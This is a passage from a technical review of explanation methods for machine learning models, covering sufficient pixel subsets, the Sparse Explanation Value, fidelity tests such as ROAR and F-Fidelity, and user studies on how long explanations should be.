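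The table shows how much of the input the explanations kept and how often they were sufficient. The test was robust sufficiency against small changes to the other pixels for images, and baseline sufficiency with BERT's mask token for text.

| Data | Kept | Sufficient | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |
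| Film reviews | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32% |

The network produces an explanation for an image in a fraction of a millisecond, whereas Anchors took about two minutes per ImageNet picture. But sufficiency is only a term in the network's training loss, which doesn't guarantee it, and nearly a fifth of the ImageNet explanations fail the sufficiency test.

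The size of the image explanations also depends on what replaces the masked pixels. In the robust test, each "masked" pixel could move by at most 0.12 from its original value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the network still receives a slightly altered copy of the whole digit, so the 1.4% of pixels are not enough on their own. When Bassan and colleagues trained the network with black as the reference, it had to keep 23.7% of the pixels. The reference also mattered for the explanations that Anchors gave for an ordinary digit classifier, which were sufficient 97.5% of the time against small changes, 91.1% with random values, and 16.1% with black.

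With random replacements, the trained network kept only 0.65% of each digit, or about five pixels, and these were sufficient 99.1% of the time. One possible reason is encoding, where the choice of components itself conveys the label, as can happen with L2X's selector. The same network chooses the pixels and learns to classify the masked image, and none of the three loss terms prevents it from encoding the label in its choice.

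### The Sparse Explanation Value

For decisions based on tables, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, count how many columns separate a case from a different decision. They compare the case with a reference, such as the average person who received the opposite decision. Each column can have either the person's value or the reference value, which gives $2^p$ combinations for $p$ columns. The *Sparse Explanation Value* (SEV) is the smallest number of columns that have to switch, and it comes in two main versions:

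- SEV⁺ starts at the reference and counts how many of the person's values produce the person's decision. These columns form the smallest sufficient set for a fixed reference.
- SEV⁻ starts at the person and counts how many reference values reverse the decision.

In one example, a model rates an applicant as high-risk. She rents her home, left education after high school and wants to borrow more than $10,000. The reference has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a smaller loan. Giving the reference the larger loan is enough to make it high-risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. But giving the applicant the smaller loan doesn't make her low-risk unless her housing or education also changes, so SEV⁻ is 2. An applicant may therefore need to change more than the one feature that was enough to refuse her.

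Decisions can have short explanations even when the model is complicated. On German credit data with 20 columns, four ordinary models had an average SEV⁺ between 1.0 and 1.1 and an average SEV⁻ between 1.3 and 1.7. Sun and colleagues also train models to have low SEV. On census income data, this training reduced a logistic regression's average SEV⁺ from 2.3 to 1.0 with little loss of accuracy, even though every column kept a non-zero weight.

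A value of 1 doesn't always mean that the decision had one main reason. In a linear model, a single column is enough if its contribution exceeds the distance between the reference's score and the decision boundary. Training can make this happen by moving the boundary close to the reference. If the typical applicant is only narrowly approved, almost any unfavourable detail counts as a complete explanation of a refusal, and one person may have several such explanations. Sun and colleagues' formula for linear models directly rewards moving the boundary closer, because the share of cases that need more than one column shrinks as the reference's score approaches the boundary. They add a penalty to keep the reference on the right side of the boundary, but it can still be close.

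SEV can also exclude columns that a person cannot change. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex from explanations on the COMPAS data, no combination of the other columns reversed the decision in 34% of cases. Training reduced that share to 3%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

The smallest sufficient set may make no sense to a person. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied the backward search for sufficient subsets to CIFAR-10 and kept only 5% of each image, about 51 pixels. The networks were slightly more confident on these scattered pixels than on the full images. Four people classified the same kind of images correctly 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and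 many of these were at the edges of the image, away from the object.

Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation* and regard it as a fault of the models and their training data. Their main evidence is that new networks can learn from the dots alone. The table shows the results for ResNet18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 95.2% |
| Complete | 5% of pixels, selected | 94.8% |
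| Complete | 5% of pixels, random | 10.1% |
| 5% of pixels, selected | 5% of pixels, selected | 95.0% |
| 5% of pixels, random | 5% of pixels, random | 51.3% |

They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, which a network could use instead of learning what the object looks like. These pixels come unchanged from the photograph, unlike those in adversarial examples, which someone alters to fool a network.

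*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) gives a reason to think the test is at fault instead. For every combination of four ImageNet photographs and five random labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel", it found a sparse set of pixels that made a vision transformer predict the label. If the same photograph contains one "sufficient" set for "shovel" and another for "gibbon", such a set doesn't show why the model classified the complete picture as it did. There are more than $10^{80}$ ways to choose 51 pixels from a CIFAR-10 picture, so a search guided by the model's output has many chances to find a pattern that happens to trigger any given class.

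The retraining result also has another possible explanation. The search has access to the original network's prediction, so the positions of the selected pixels may encode that prediction, and a new network could learn to decode it. This would explain why the new network is about as accurate as the original, and why a second ResNet18 trained on complete pictures classified only 26% of the images made from selected pixels correctly. A useful control would be to select pixels for random labels and train a new network on them. If the network learned to predict those labels, the information would be coming from the selection.

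Two other findings suggest that the problem lies partly in the models. The sufficient sets were smaller for misclassified pictures than for correctly classified ones, although the networks were less confident on the misclassified pictures and should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. And when Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks with a random fifth of the pixels set to zero, the sufficient sets grew, and ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted photographs rose from 75% to 80%. A well-behaved model should also be uncertain when 95% of a picture is missing. High confidence in that case is a fault in how the model responds to masked inputs, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the object when the whole picture is there.

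The size of the smallest set is therefore hard to interpret by itself. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) finds that larger image models tend to need fewer pixels to reproduce their original classification. By Carter and colleagues' reasoning, larger models would then overinterpret more, but a better model may also recognise an object from less of it. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the set still preserves the prediction when the masked pixels are filled in differently, and whether the same search finds an equally small set for a wrong label.

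## Can fidelity scores decide between references?

Researchers who propose a new reference usually defend it with a fidelity score. They mask the components that their explanation ranks highest and show that the model's output falls further than it does with a rival explanation. But masking components in this test also requires a reference, so fidelity scores can't replace the argument about what it means for information to be missing.

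### Deletion and insertion curves

Let $S_k$ be the $k$ components that an explanation ranks highest, $D$ the set of all components, and $v(S)$ the model's output when we keep the components in $S$ and fill in the rest. The *deletion curve* plots $v(D \setminus S_k)$ against $k$. We start with the complete input and mask components in order of importance, so a good ranking makes the curve fall quickly. The *insertion curve* plots $v(S_k)$ against $k$. We start with everything masked and restore components in the same order, so a good ranking makes the curve rise quickly.

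Most fidelity scores are points on these two curves or areas under them. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, apply two of them to graph neural networks, whose input is a set of nodes joined by edges:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = v(D) - v(D \setminus S_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = v(D) - v(S_k).$$

High comprehensiveness is good. Sufficiency in this form measures what the output loses, so low values are good.

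People who work on graphs also call these scores *Fidelity+* and *Fidelity−*. Some use the model's probabilities, as in the formulas above, while Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, count correct predictions. For $N$ inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, predicted classes $c(\cdot)$ and explanations $S_i$,

$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(\mathbb{1}[c(x_i) = y_i] - \mathbb{1}[c(x_i \text{ without } S_i) = y_i]\Big),$$

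where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $\text{Fid}^-$ has the same form but keeps only $S_i$ in the second term. If a model is right on 90 of 100 inputs, on 30 after we mask the explanations, and on 85 when we keep nothing else, then $\text{Fid}^+$ is 0.60 and $\text{Fid}^-$ is 0.05.

An explanation can do well on one fidelity score and badly on the other. *TVE* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) reports that LIME's explanations of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 had excellent Fidelity+ but poor Fidelity−. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that similar differences occur on sentences from film reviews because one or two words may be enough to produce the prediction, although many words would have to be removed to change it.

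### Comparing explanations of equal size

An explanation that lists every component has a perfect sufficiency score, because it leaves nothing to mask. More generally, larger explanations tend to score better on both measures, so a comparison is fair only if the explanations are the same size. Gui and colleagues therefore fix the share of edges that each explanation may select and plot the scores for a range of shares.

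To get a single score, we have to average over sizes, and the result depends on which sizes we include. Rathee and colleagues average the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of components. Wang and colleagues take the area under the curve from 0% to 100%, which equals the average score over all sizes.

Suppose explanation A lowers the output by 0.6 at every size, while B lowers it by 0.4 at sizes up to 10% and by 0.8 at larger sizes. A has the higher average over five sizes (0.60 against 0.56), but B has the larger area (0.76 against 0.60). The average favours short explanations, while the area gives little weight to the sizes a person would read. The area also includes masks that hide nearly everything, where the input is least like the training data.

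### How a test favours its own reference

Suppose a model adds two columns and we want to explain its output for the row (5, 6). The average row is (1, 5). With zero as the reference, the columns get credits of 5 and 6, so the second ranks first. With the average row as the reference, they get 4 and 1, so the first column ranks first. We test each explanation by masking its top-ranked column and recording how far the output falls.

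| Explanation made with | Fall when the test fills in zero | Fall when the test fills in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 1 |
| Average row | 5 | 4 |

Each explanation scores better on the test that uses its own reference. Both are correct, because the second column contributes more to the difference from zero and the first contributes more to the difference from the average row. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would conclude that the reference used in that test was better.

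A crossed design, which tests every explanation with every filler, exposes the problem. Let $s_{AB}$ be the score of an explanation made with reference A and tested with reference B. The average advantage of matching the test is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_{AA} - s_{BA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{AB})\big],$$

which is $\tfrac12[(6-5)+(4-1)] = 2$ in the example.

### The crossed design in BASED-XAI

In *BASED-XAI*, Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022) objected that Haug and colleagues had tested all their references with a single filler, and instead used a crossed design on one synthetic and four real tables. They explained small neural networks with Deep SHAP, integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP, using four references. They then masked columns in order of importance with three fillers: the column's median, a random value from the column, and the maximum distance filler, which moves each value as far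 as possible from the original.

The score in the table is the area between the curve for a random order and the curve for the explanation, averaged over the data sets, methods and fillers. A higher score is better.

| Reference for the explanation | Columns ranked for each row | One ranking for all rows |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar rows | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Column medians | 0.081 | 0.109 |
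| Sample of training rows | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Rows from the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

References drawn from the training data or the opposite class did more than twice as well as medians when each row had its own ranking, but only slightly better when all rows shared one ranking. This may be because a fixed reference such as the median gives no credit to a column that already holds the reference value, and these columns differ from row to row. If so, medians should do better when the test also fills in medians, because such a column then doesn't change in the test either.

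The published averages can't show whether this happened, because they combine all three fillers. Only the median appears in both lists, so only one of the 12 combinations is a match. Hameed and colleagues recognise that matching could distort the results, but don't measure by how much.

We learn more from their results about the fillers used in the tests. They trained a network on shuffled labels to measure how well a model performs when it has learned nothing useful. A model that has only lost information should not fall below this floor. If it does, the filler is probably misleading it, which Li and Janson would call spoofing. The area below the floor was 0.024 for the maximum distance filler, compared with 0.007 for medians and 0.008 for random values. On the synthetic data, the maximum distance filler pushed performance below the floor by the time it had replaced little more than the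 first 15% of the columns. A steep fall in performance is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless we know the filler didn't cause it.

Hameed and colleagues also added four columns of random noise to every table. A good explanation should rank these columns near the bottom. On Spambase, a collection of emails, explanations based on training rows or the opposite class ranked the noise lower than those based on medians or similar rows. This check masks nothing after the explanation is made, so no reference can gain from matching the test. But it tests only the bottom of the ranking, and an overfitted network may use the noise a little.

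### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They applied it to ResNet-50 and ImageNet as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every image with the explanation method.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top pixels with the mean value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on altered test images.

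The new network has learned from images that contain the filler, so a drop in accuracy can no longer be explained by the filler being unfamiliar. ROAR has to train a separate network for each explanation method, which takes a lot of compute.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network can use whatever information is left. Suppose two columns are always equal and the original model uses only the first. A correct explanation ranks the first column highest, but after we remove that column, the new model learns to use the second and loses no accuracy. The correct explanation then scores no better than one that ranks an irrelevant column first. ROAR measures how much information was in the removed components only, which can differ from how much the original model relied on them.

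Rong and colleagues raised another objection in 2022, which Zheng and colleagues repeat. The pattern of removed pixels can encode the class. If an explanation outlines a cat accurately, removing those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a cat, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole. The network's accuracy then stays high, so the explanation gets a bad score even though it is good.

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), avoids retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. But this filler resembles a blur, so the test may favour explanations made with a blurred reference. Rong and colleagues also argue that a good test should rank explanation methods in the same order whether it removes the most or the least important components first. This is a useful check,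 but the two rankings can legitimately differ, because an explanation can be sufficient without being comprehensive.

### Fine-tuning and bounded removal

F-Fidelity retrains the model only once and without using any explanation. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs from which they have removed up to a share $\beta$ of the components at random. As with EVAL-X, the random masks give nothing away about the class, and one copy can test every explanation. The test also never removes more than the copy has learned to handle. If an explanation contains $s$ of $n$ components and we want to remove a random share $\alpha$ of them, the method reduces that share to

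$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha,\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\right).$$

For an image with 1,000 patches and an explanation of 400 patches, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it removes 100 patches instead of 200. The earlier method R-Fidelity also removes a random part of the explanation, but without fine-tuning or an upper limit.

To check these scores, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to existing explanations, giving six versions of each. Versions with less noise should score better. The table shows how well deletion tests recovered this order for ResNet classifiers, over explanation sizes from 5% to 95%. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse.

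| Images and explanation | Ordinary test | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, the ordinary test and ROAR ranked the versions almost backwards, generally placing the noisier ones higher. GradCAM tends to highlight one compact region, whereas noise scatters the removed pixels over the whole picture. Scattered holes may disrupt a convolutional network more than one hole of the same area. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's errors to the leak through the mask and to possible difficulties in training the new networks.

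Removing only part of the explanation seems to account for most of the improvement, since R-Fidelity matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows. Insertion tests recovered the correct order in all four rows, even without correction. But on sensor readings from a boiler, insertion did worse than deletion. Insertion's correlation was 0.22 for the ordinary test, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. Always using insertion therefore doesn't solve the problem.

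The upper limit on removal can also help determine how long an explanation should be. Suppose 50 components matter much more than the rest and the explanation ranks them first. The score rises as the tested explanation grows to 50 components. Once the limit applies, the test removes the same number of components from an ever longer list, so it removes fewer of the important ones and the score falls. Zheng and colleagues prove this for Shapley values under idealised assumptions, including that components fall into tiers of equal importance.

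These experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect noise in an explanation, but not that it can rank references, because the six versions of each explanation all come from the same original. Fine-tuning also doesn't help the test catch errors about patches that look like its own filler. If the filler is black, an explanation that wrongly ignores a black patch isn't penalized, because replacing that patch with black leaves the image unchanged. Hase and colleagues' objection to scoring explanations with a separately trained model applies here too.

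### Tests with a known answer

If we know which components a model uses, we can check an explanation against them without masking anything. But it is hard to know what the model uses. Rathee and colleagues warn that a trained network may not rely on the answer researchers plant in a synthetic data set.

Gui and colleagues' traffic test illustrates the risk. They generated 2,000 small road maps in which streams of cars and bicycles cross a congested junction, and labelled each map by which kind had more streams. An explanation's score is 1 minus the share of its ranking, counted from the top, needed to cover all the true streams, so an explanation that covers them in its top 5% scores 0.95. Methods that rank whole paths through the network scored better than methods that rank single roads.

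But each kind of traffic has either one or two streams, and the two numbers are never equal. Two bicycle streams always mean one car stream, so a network can get every label right by counting only the bicycle streams. An explanation that left out the cars would describe such a network correctly but fail the test. Both networks that Gui and colleagues trained for this task were 100% accurate, but that doesn't tell us whether they had learned to use both kinds of traffic or only one.

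Rathee and colleagues try to make sure that the network uses the edges they plant, which they call decoys. They start with nodes that the network misclassifies and connect each one to training nodes that have its correct label. They then retrain the network and keep only the nodes whose predictions have become correct. A good explanation of these predictions should point to the decoys. If they added ten decoys and an explanation lists eight edges, six of them decoys, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6.

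The change in the prediction is good evidence that some of the decoys matter, but not that all of them do. If two of the ten edges were enough to change the prediction, a faithful explanation might list only those two, and its recall would be 0.2. Retraining can also change a prediction for unrelated reasons.

### Current tests on language models

Two recent studies show how differently researchers mask the inputs of language models. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, make the model ignore the masked tokens, as in the training of AT2, so they need no filler. They mask at most 20% of the context, once starting with the most influential tokens and once with the least influential. The score, *symmetric relevance gain*, is the difference between the two curves:

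$$\text{SRG} = \text{average over } k \text{ of } \big[Q_{\text{least}}(k) - Q_{\text{most}}(k)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the output, such as its similarity to the original answer. The subtraction cancels any damage that masking does regardless of which tokens are missing. This is a sensible design, and the 20% limit keeps the inputs fairly close to the originals.

On 350 questions for Llama-3.1-8B, AttnLRP, which traces relevance backwards through the network, scored 0.323, and Lan and colleagues' own method scored 0.315. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, scored 0.082, and a random ranking scored about zero. AtMan scored only 0.055, so an explanation method can mask tokens in much the same way as the test, by changing the model's attention, and still do badly. This is possibly because AtMan changes the attention to one token at a time,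 while the test masks many together.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, study models that answer questions about images. Their test blurs image regions and replaces text tokens with padding, in up to 20 steps. At each step, they measure the probability the model assigns to its original response. They rescale the results so that the complete input scores 1 and the fully masked input scores 0.

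They also replace each point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, which hides any later rise in the output. In the "not bad film" example, masking "not" lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.1, and masking "bad" as well raises it to 0.5. The adjusted curve would fall to 0.1 and stay there, so it would not show the interaction between the two words.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, sets the weights of images and text by replacing each with padding, and their test also replaces text with padding. This overlap doesn't seem to explain most of VTRACE's lead. In the test that masks both images and text, removing the weighting step raised the deletion score (lower is better) from 0.187 to 0.200, while the scores of the best rival method on each benchmark averaged about 0.22.

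Rankings of methods do not carry over well between the two studies. Attention rollout scored a quarter as much as AttnLRP in Lan and colleagues' test, but slightly more than AttnLRP on three of six benchmarks in Yuan and colleagues' insertion test on images. The studies used different models, tasks and ways of masking, so we can't tell which of these caused the change.

### Separating a bad explanation from a bad reference

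A low fidelity score can mean that the explanation used a bad reference, that the method summarised the model's outputs badly, or that the filler used in the test distorted the model's output. To tell these apart, an experiment has to vary all three and include a ranking known to be correct.

For example, we could train a network on a table with 50 columns, ten of which determine the label. If we generate these ten independently of each other and of the rest, replacing a value in one of them with another from the same column of the training data always produces an ordinary row. We can then check, without giving the network unfamiliar inputs, that it uses each of the ten and ignores the other 40. Next, we explain its predictions with several references, using both LIME's regression and Shapley values. We add a correct ranking, which puts the ten columns first, and a random one. We then test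 every ranking with every filler, masking ten columns each time.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The correct ranking does no better than the random one under one filler | The test's filler |
| Both LIME and Shapley values fail with one reference but succeed with others | The explanation's reference |
| LIME fails with every reference and Shapley values succeed | LIME's summary |

We should drop any filler that produces the first result before checking for the other two. None of the published studies above includes all of these comparisons.

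The experiment can show whether an explanation finds the ten columns that the network uses, but not which order is right among them, because the order can depend on the reference, as it does for the row (5, 6). The experiment also leaves out the hardest case, correlated columns. For these, the right answer depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data, and we have to decide that before we can score the explanation.

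## Do smaller explanations serve people better?

The case for giving up some fidelity depends on an assumption about readers, namely that a short explanation is more useful to them than a long one. This is hardly in doubt for an explanation with 200 weights. In practice, though, the choice is more often between five components and ten, and the answer may depend on what people want to do with the explanation. Someone who works with a lending model may want to:

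- predict what the model will output, for example if an applicant's income rises;
- notice when an output is wrong;
- choose the better of two models;
- make a better decision about an applicant.

An explanation can also make people more confident, but this is only useful if they are confident about the right decisions.

### Choosing and repairing models

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in three experiments. In the first, participants chose between two classifiers that separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was trained on raw newsgroup posts, and the other on posts with many of the words that don't generalise removed. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). The participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace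 for small paid tasks, and 100 people saw each version of the explanations. They were shown six posts with six highlighted words each, and were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages.

In the second experiment, ten people read ten-word explanations of ten posts and marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Five new people then reviewed each retrained classifier, and a third round brought the number of classifiers to 250. The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, although the participants were not machine learning experts and each chain of three reviews took only about 11 minutes.

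The third experiment used a classifier of wolves and huskies that was deliberately trained badly, on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. Twenty-seven graduate students looked at ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

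These experiments show that a short explanation can reveal a serious fault, but Ribeiro and colleagues never varied the length of explanations within an experiment, so we can't tell whether a longer one would have done worse.

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) varied the number of features from 1 to 19. They asked 796 people on Mechanical Turk which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and both were tested on New York listings. Participants saw bar charts of feature importance from SHAP, from one of two simple regression models, or from random numbers, which served as a placebo. Participants chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP, 50.9% and 54.2% with the two regression models, and 54.8% with the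 placebo.

Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features mattered. The estimated effect on the log odds of a correct choice was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of one extra feature, however, the result is weak evidence that length makes no difference. Within that interval, someone who is right half the time with one feature could be right anywhere from 37% to 75% of the time with 19.

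LIME's explanations may have helped more than these did because of what the participants already knew. Most people know that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but few could tell from the weights on bedrooms and review scores that a model had been trained on data from the wrong city, however many weights they saw.

### Predicting outputs and catching mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two columns (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its coefficients. The apartments and, with one exception, the model's rounded predictions were the same for everyone, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers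 presented the model.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-column model were best at predicting its outputs. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-column model without coefficients, even though following it would have made their own estimates more accurate. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's outputs and at estimating prices. This comparison was not planned in advance, but it supports short explanations.

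The results on catching mistakes were different. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this error less than people who did not. The difference disappeared in an experiment where a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, and in another where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the difference to information overload. However, the experiment with the message used only the two-column model, and two coefficients are not much information. The coefficients may have drawn attention away from the apartment, in which case shortening an explanation would not solve the problem.

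Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured more directly how much an explanation's length hinders its readers. They wrote sets of if–then rules about the food and medicine that suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria. In the experiment on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines.

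Each extra line added about one second to the time people needed for a correct answer, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two subject areas. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. The type of question mattered more, as working out whether a change in the input would alter the answer took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predicting an output and led to more mistakes. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people may have compensated for longer rules by taking more time. With a fixed time limit, they might have made more errors instead.

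Neither study tests the trade-off between fidelity and brevity. The two coefficients were the whole two-column model, and the alien rules always contained everything needed for the right answer. Someone who sees only two of a larger model's eight coefficients cannot predict what happens when one of the other six columns changes.

### The 2026 audit of Shapley explanations

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, studied whether explanations improve decisions and whether the usual benchmark scores predict which explanations people find useful. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets. The data sets covered maternal health, credit (two sets), income and card fraud, and had 6 to 54 columns each. Logistic regression and LightGBM, a tree-based model, made the predictions.

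For each case, participants decided whether there was a risk. They rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values, short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the data. Some cases had no explanation, as a control. The other cases had explanations that used one of eight references, assigned at random. For each reference, the researchers trained a network to output the Shapley values in one pass, so that differences between software packages would not affect the comparison.

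The table shows two benchmark scores and three human outcomes. A low sparsity rank means the attributions are concentrated on few columns. The insertion score comes from an insertion curve for the model's certainty, and higher is better. The human outcomes are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each reference with no explanation, and the ratios for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

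| Reference | Sparsity rank | Insertion score | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3.97 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 4.39 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 5.25 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal sampling | 4.40 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each column drawn separately | 4.98 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional sampling | 5.68 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
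| Counterfactual search | 5.17 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Rows with a chosen output | 2.15 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No reference reliably made decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident, especially conditional sampling, counterfactual search and the mean. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this added confidence could lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The warning is reasonable, though a direct test would check whether explanations made people accept more of the model's wrong scores.

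The accuracy results are also imprecise. For the reference that draws each column separately, the 95% interval runs from about 0.81 to 1.74. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 77% to 87% of the time with one. The study therefore found no benefit but cannot rule out a moderate one.

The benchmark scores did not predict which explanations people found clear. Drawing the reference only from rows with a chosen output, such as approved applicants, gave the best sparsity and insertion scores, but people tended to find these explanations confusing. The zero reference had the best deletion score and the worst clarity rating. Because the study was blinded, participants probably didn't know which comparison the bars were based on, and a contrast with approved applicants is hard to understand if they aren't mentioned. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues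 also tested whether the scores predicted clarity and confidence in individual cases, controlling for difficulty and experience, and found no positive association.

They report that sparser attributions went with lower confidence and take this as evidence against the idea that simpler explanations are easier to understand. But every explanation had four bars, so the study did not compare short explanations with long ones. Sparsity here measures how unevenly the credit is spread over all the columns. A sparse explanation might have one long bar and three short ones, while a less sparse one might have four bars of similar length, which people could see as four good reasons. Lower confidence may also be an advantage when the decision is wrong.

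### Quick decisions and audits

Short explanations may suit people who have little time, such as an analyst with hundreds of transactions to review, but they can omit what an auditor needs to see. If a lending model subtracts a few points for a certain postcode, that column might rank fifth for every applicant and never appear in a list of four. The list would be accurate and would satisfy a rule such as Regulation B that requires the principal reasons, but an auditor who relied on it would miss the postcode.

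Readers may assume that a column missing from the explanation is irrelevant. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) address this kind of mistake, where users infer something false that was not in the explanation. They propose pairing explanations so that one compensates for the other. For the lending model, a second list could show every column that ever moves a score by more than a point.

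*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to testing the trade-off between fidelity and sparsity. It distinguishes *soundness*, whether everything in an explanation is true of the system, from *completeness*, how much of the system the explanation covers. Seventeen people listened to songs from a recommender that used 100 decision trees, and said why they thought it had chosen each song. The most sound explanations described the actual trees. The least sound described a very sparse surrogate, a tree with a single feature fitted to imitate the recommender's outputs. The more complete explanations covered more of the process and more of the listeners whose tastes the recommender had compared.

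Three of the four people who understood the system best had the explanations that were highest in both. Most people with medium explanations scored near the bottom, though the researchers had expected those explanations to work best. When soundness was very low, people found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them. These results count against oversimplifying, but each of the four groups had only about four people, and a researcher asked them about every song. People who are free to ignore a long explanation may learn less from it.

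### Grouping components instead of dropping them

Combining components can also shorten an explanation. People can hold only a few items in memory, but one item can stand for several, as when someone remembers the letters "CIAFBINSA" as CIA, FBI and NSA. A lender could similarly combine income, savings and debts into "finances".

Grouping can remove some of the disagreement between references. In the earlier model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, marginal and conditional sampling divided the credit differently between the last two columns, but as a group they get 5 under both methods. However, a group can also hide effects that cancel. If income adds 5 points and debts subtract 5, a "finances" group containing both gets zero.

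Lage and colleagues found that new groups slowed people down. They named combinations of conditions that appeared repeatedly in the rules, then used the names in place of the full conditions. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the names than with the conditions written out, and each additional combination added about 6 seconds. The names were new to them, so they had to look up what each one meant. People treat "CIA" as a unit because they already know it, so familiar groups such as "finances" may do better, but the experiment didn't test any.

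How an explanation presents its components also affects how hard it is to read, so two explanations with five columns each can differ a great deal in difficulty. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) counts the visual pieces in a chart instead of the number of columns. A curve that changes direction three times has four pieces, while a bar counts as a single item with its own weight. The method draws smoothed curves for a few columns and bars for others. In tests that included a study with 398 users, this mixture could reduce mental effort without making the displayed model less accurate, or make the model more accurate without extra effort.

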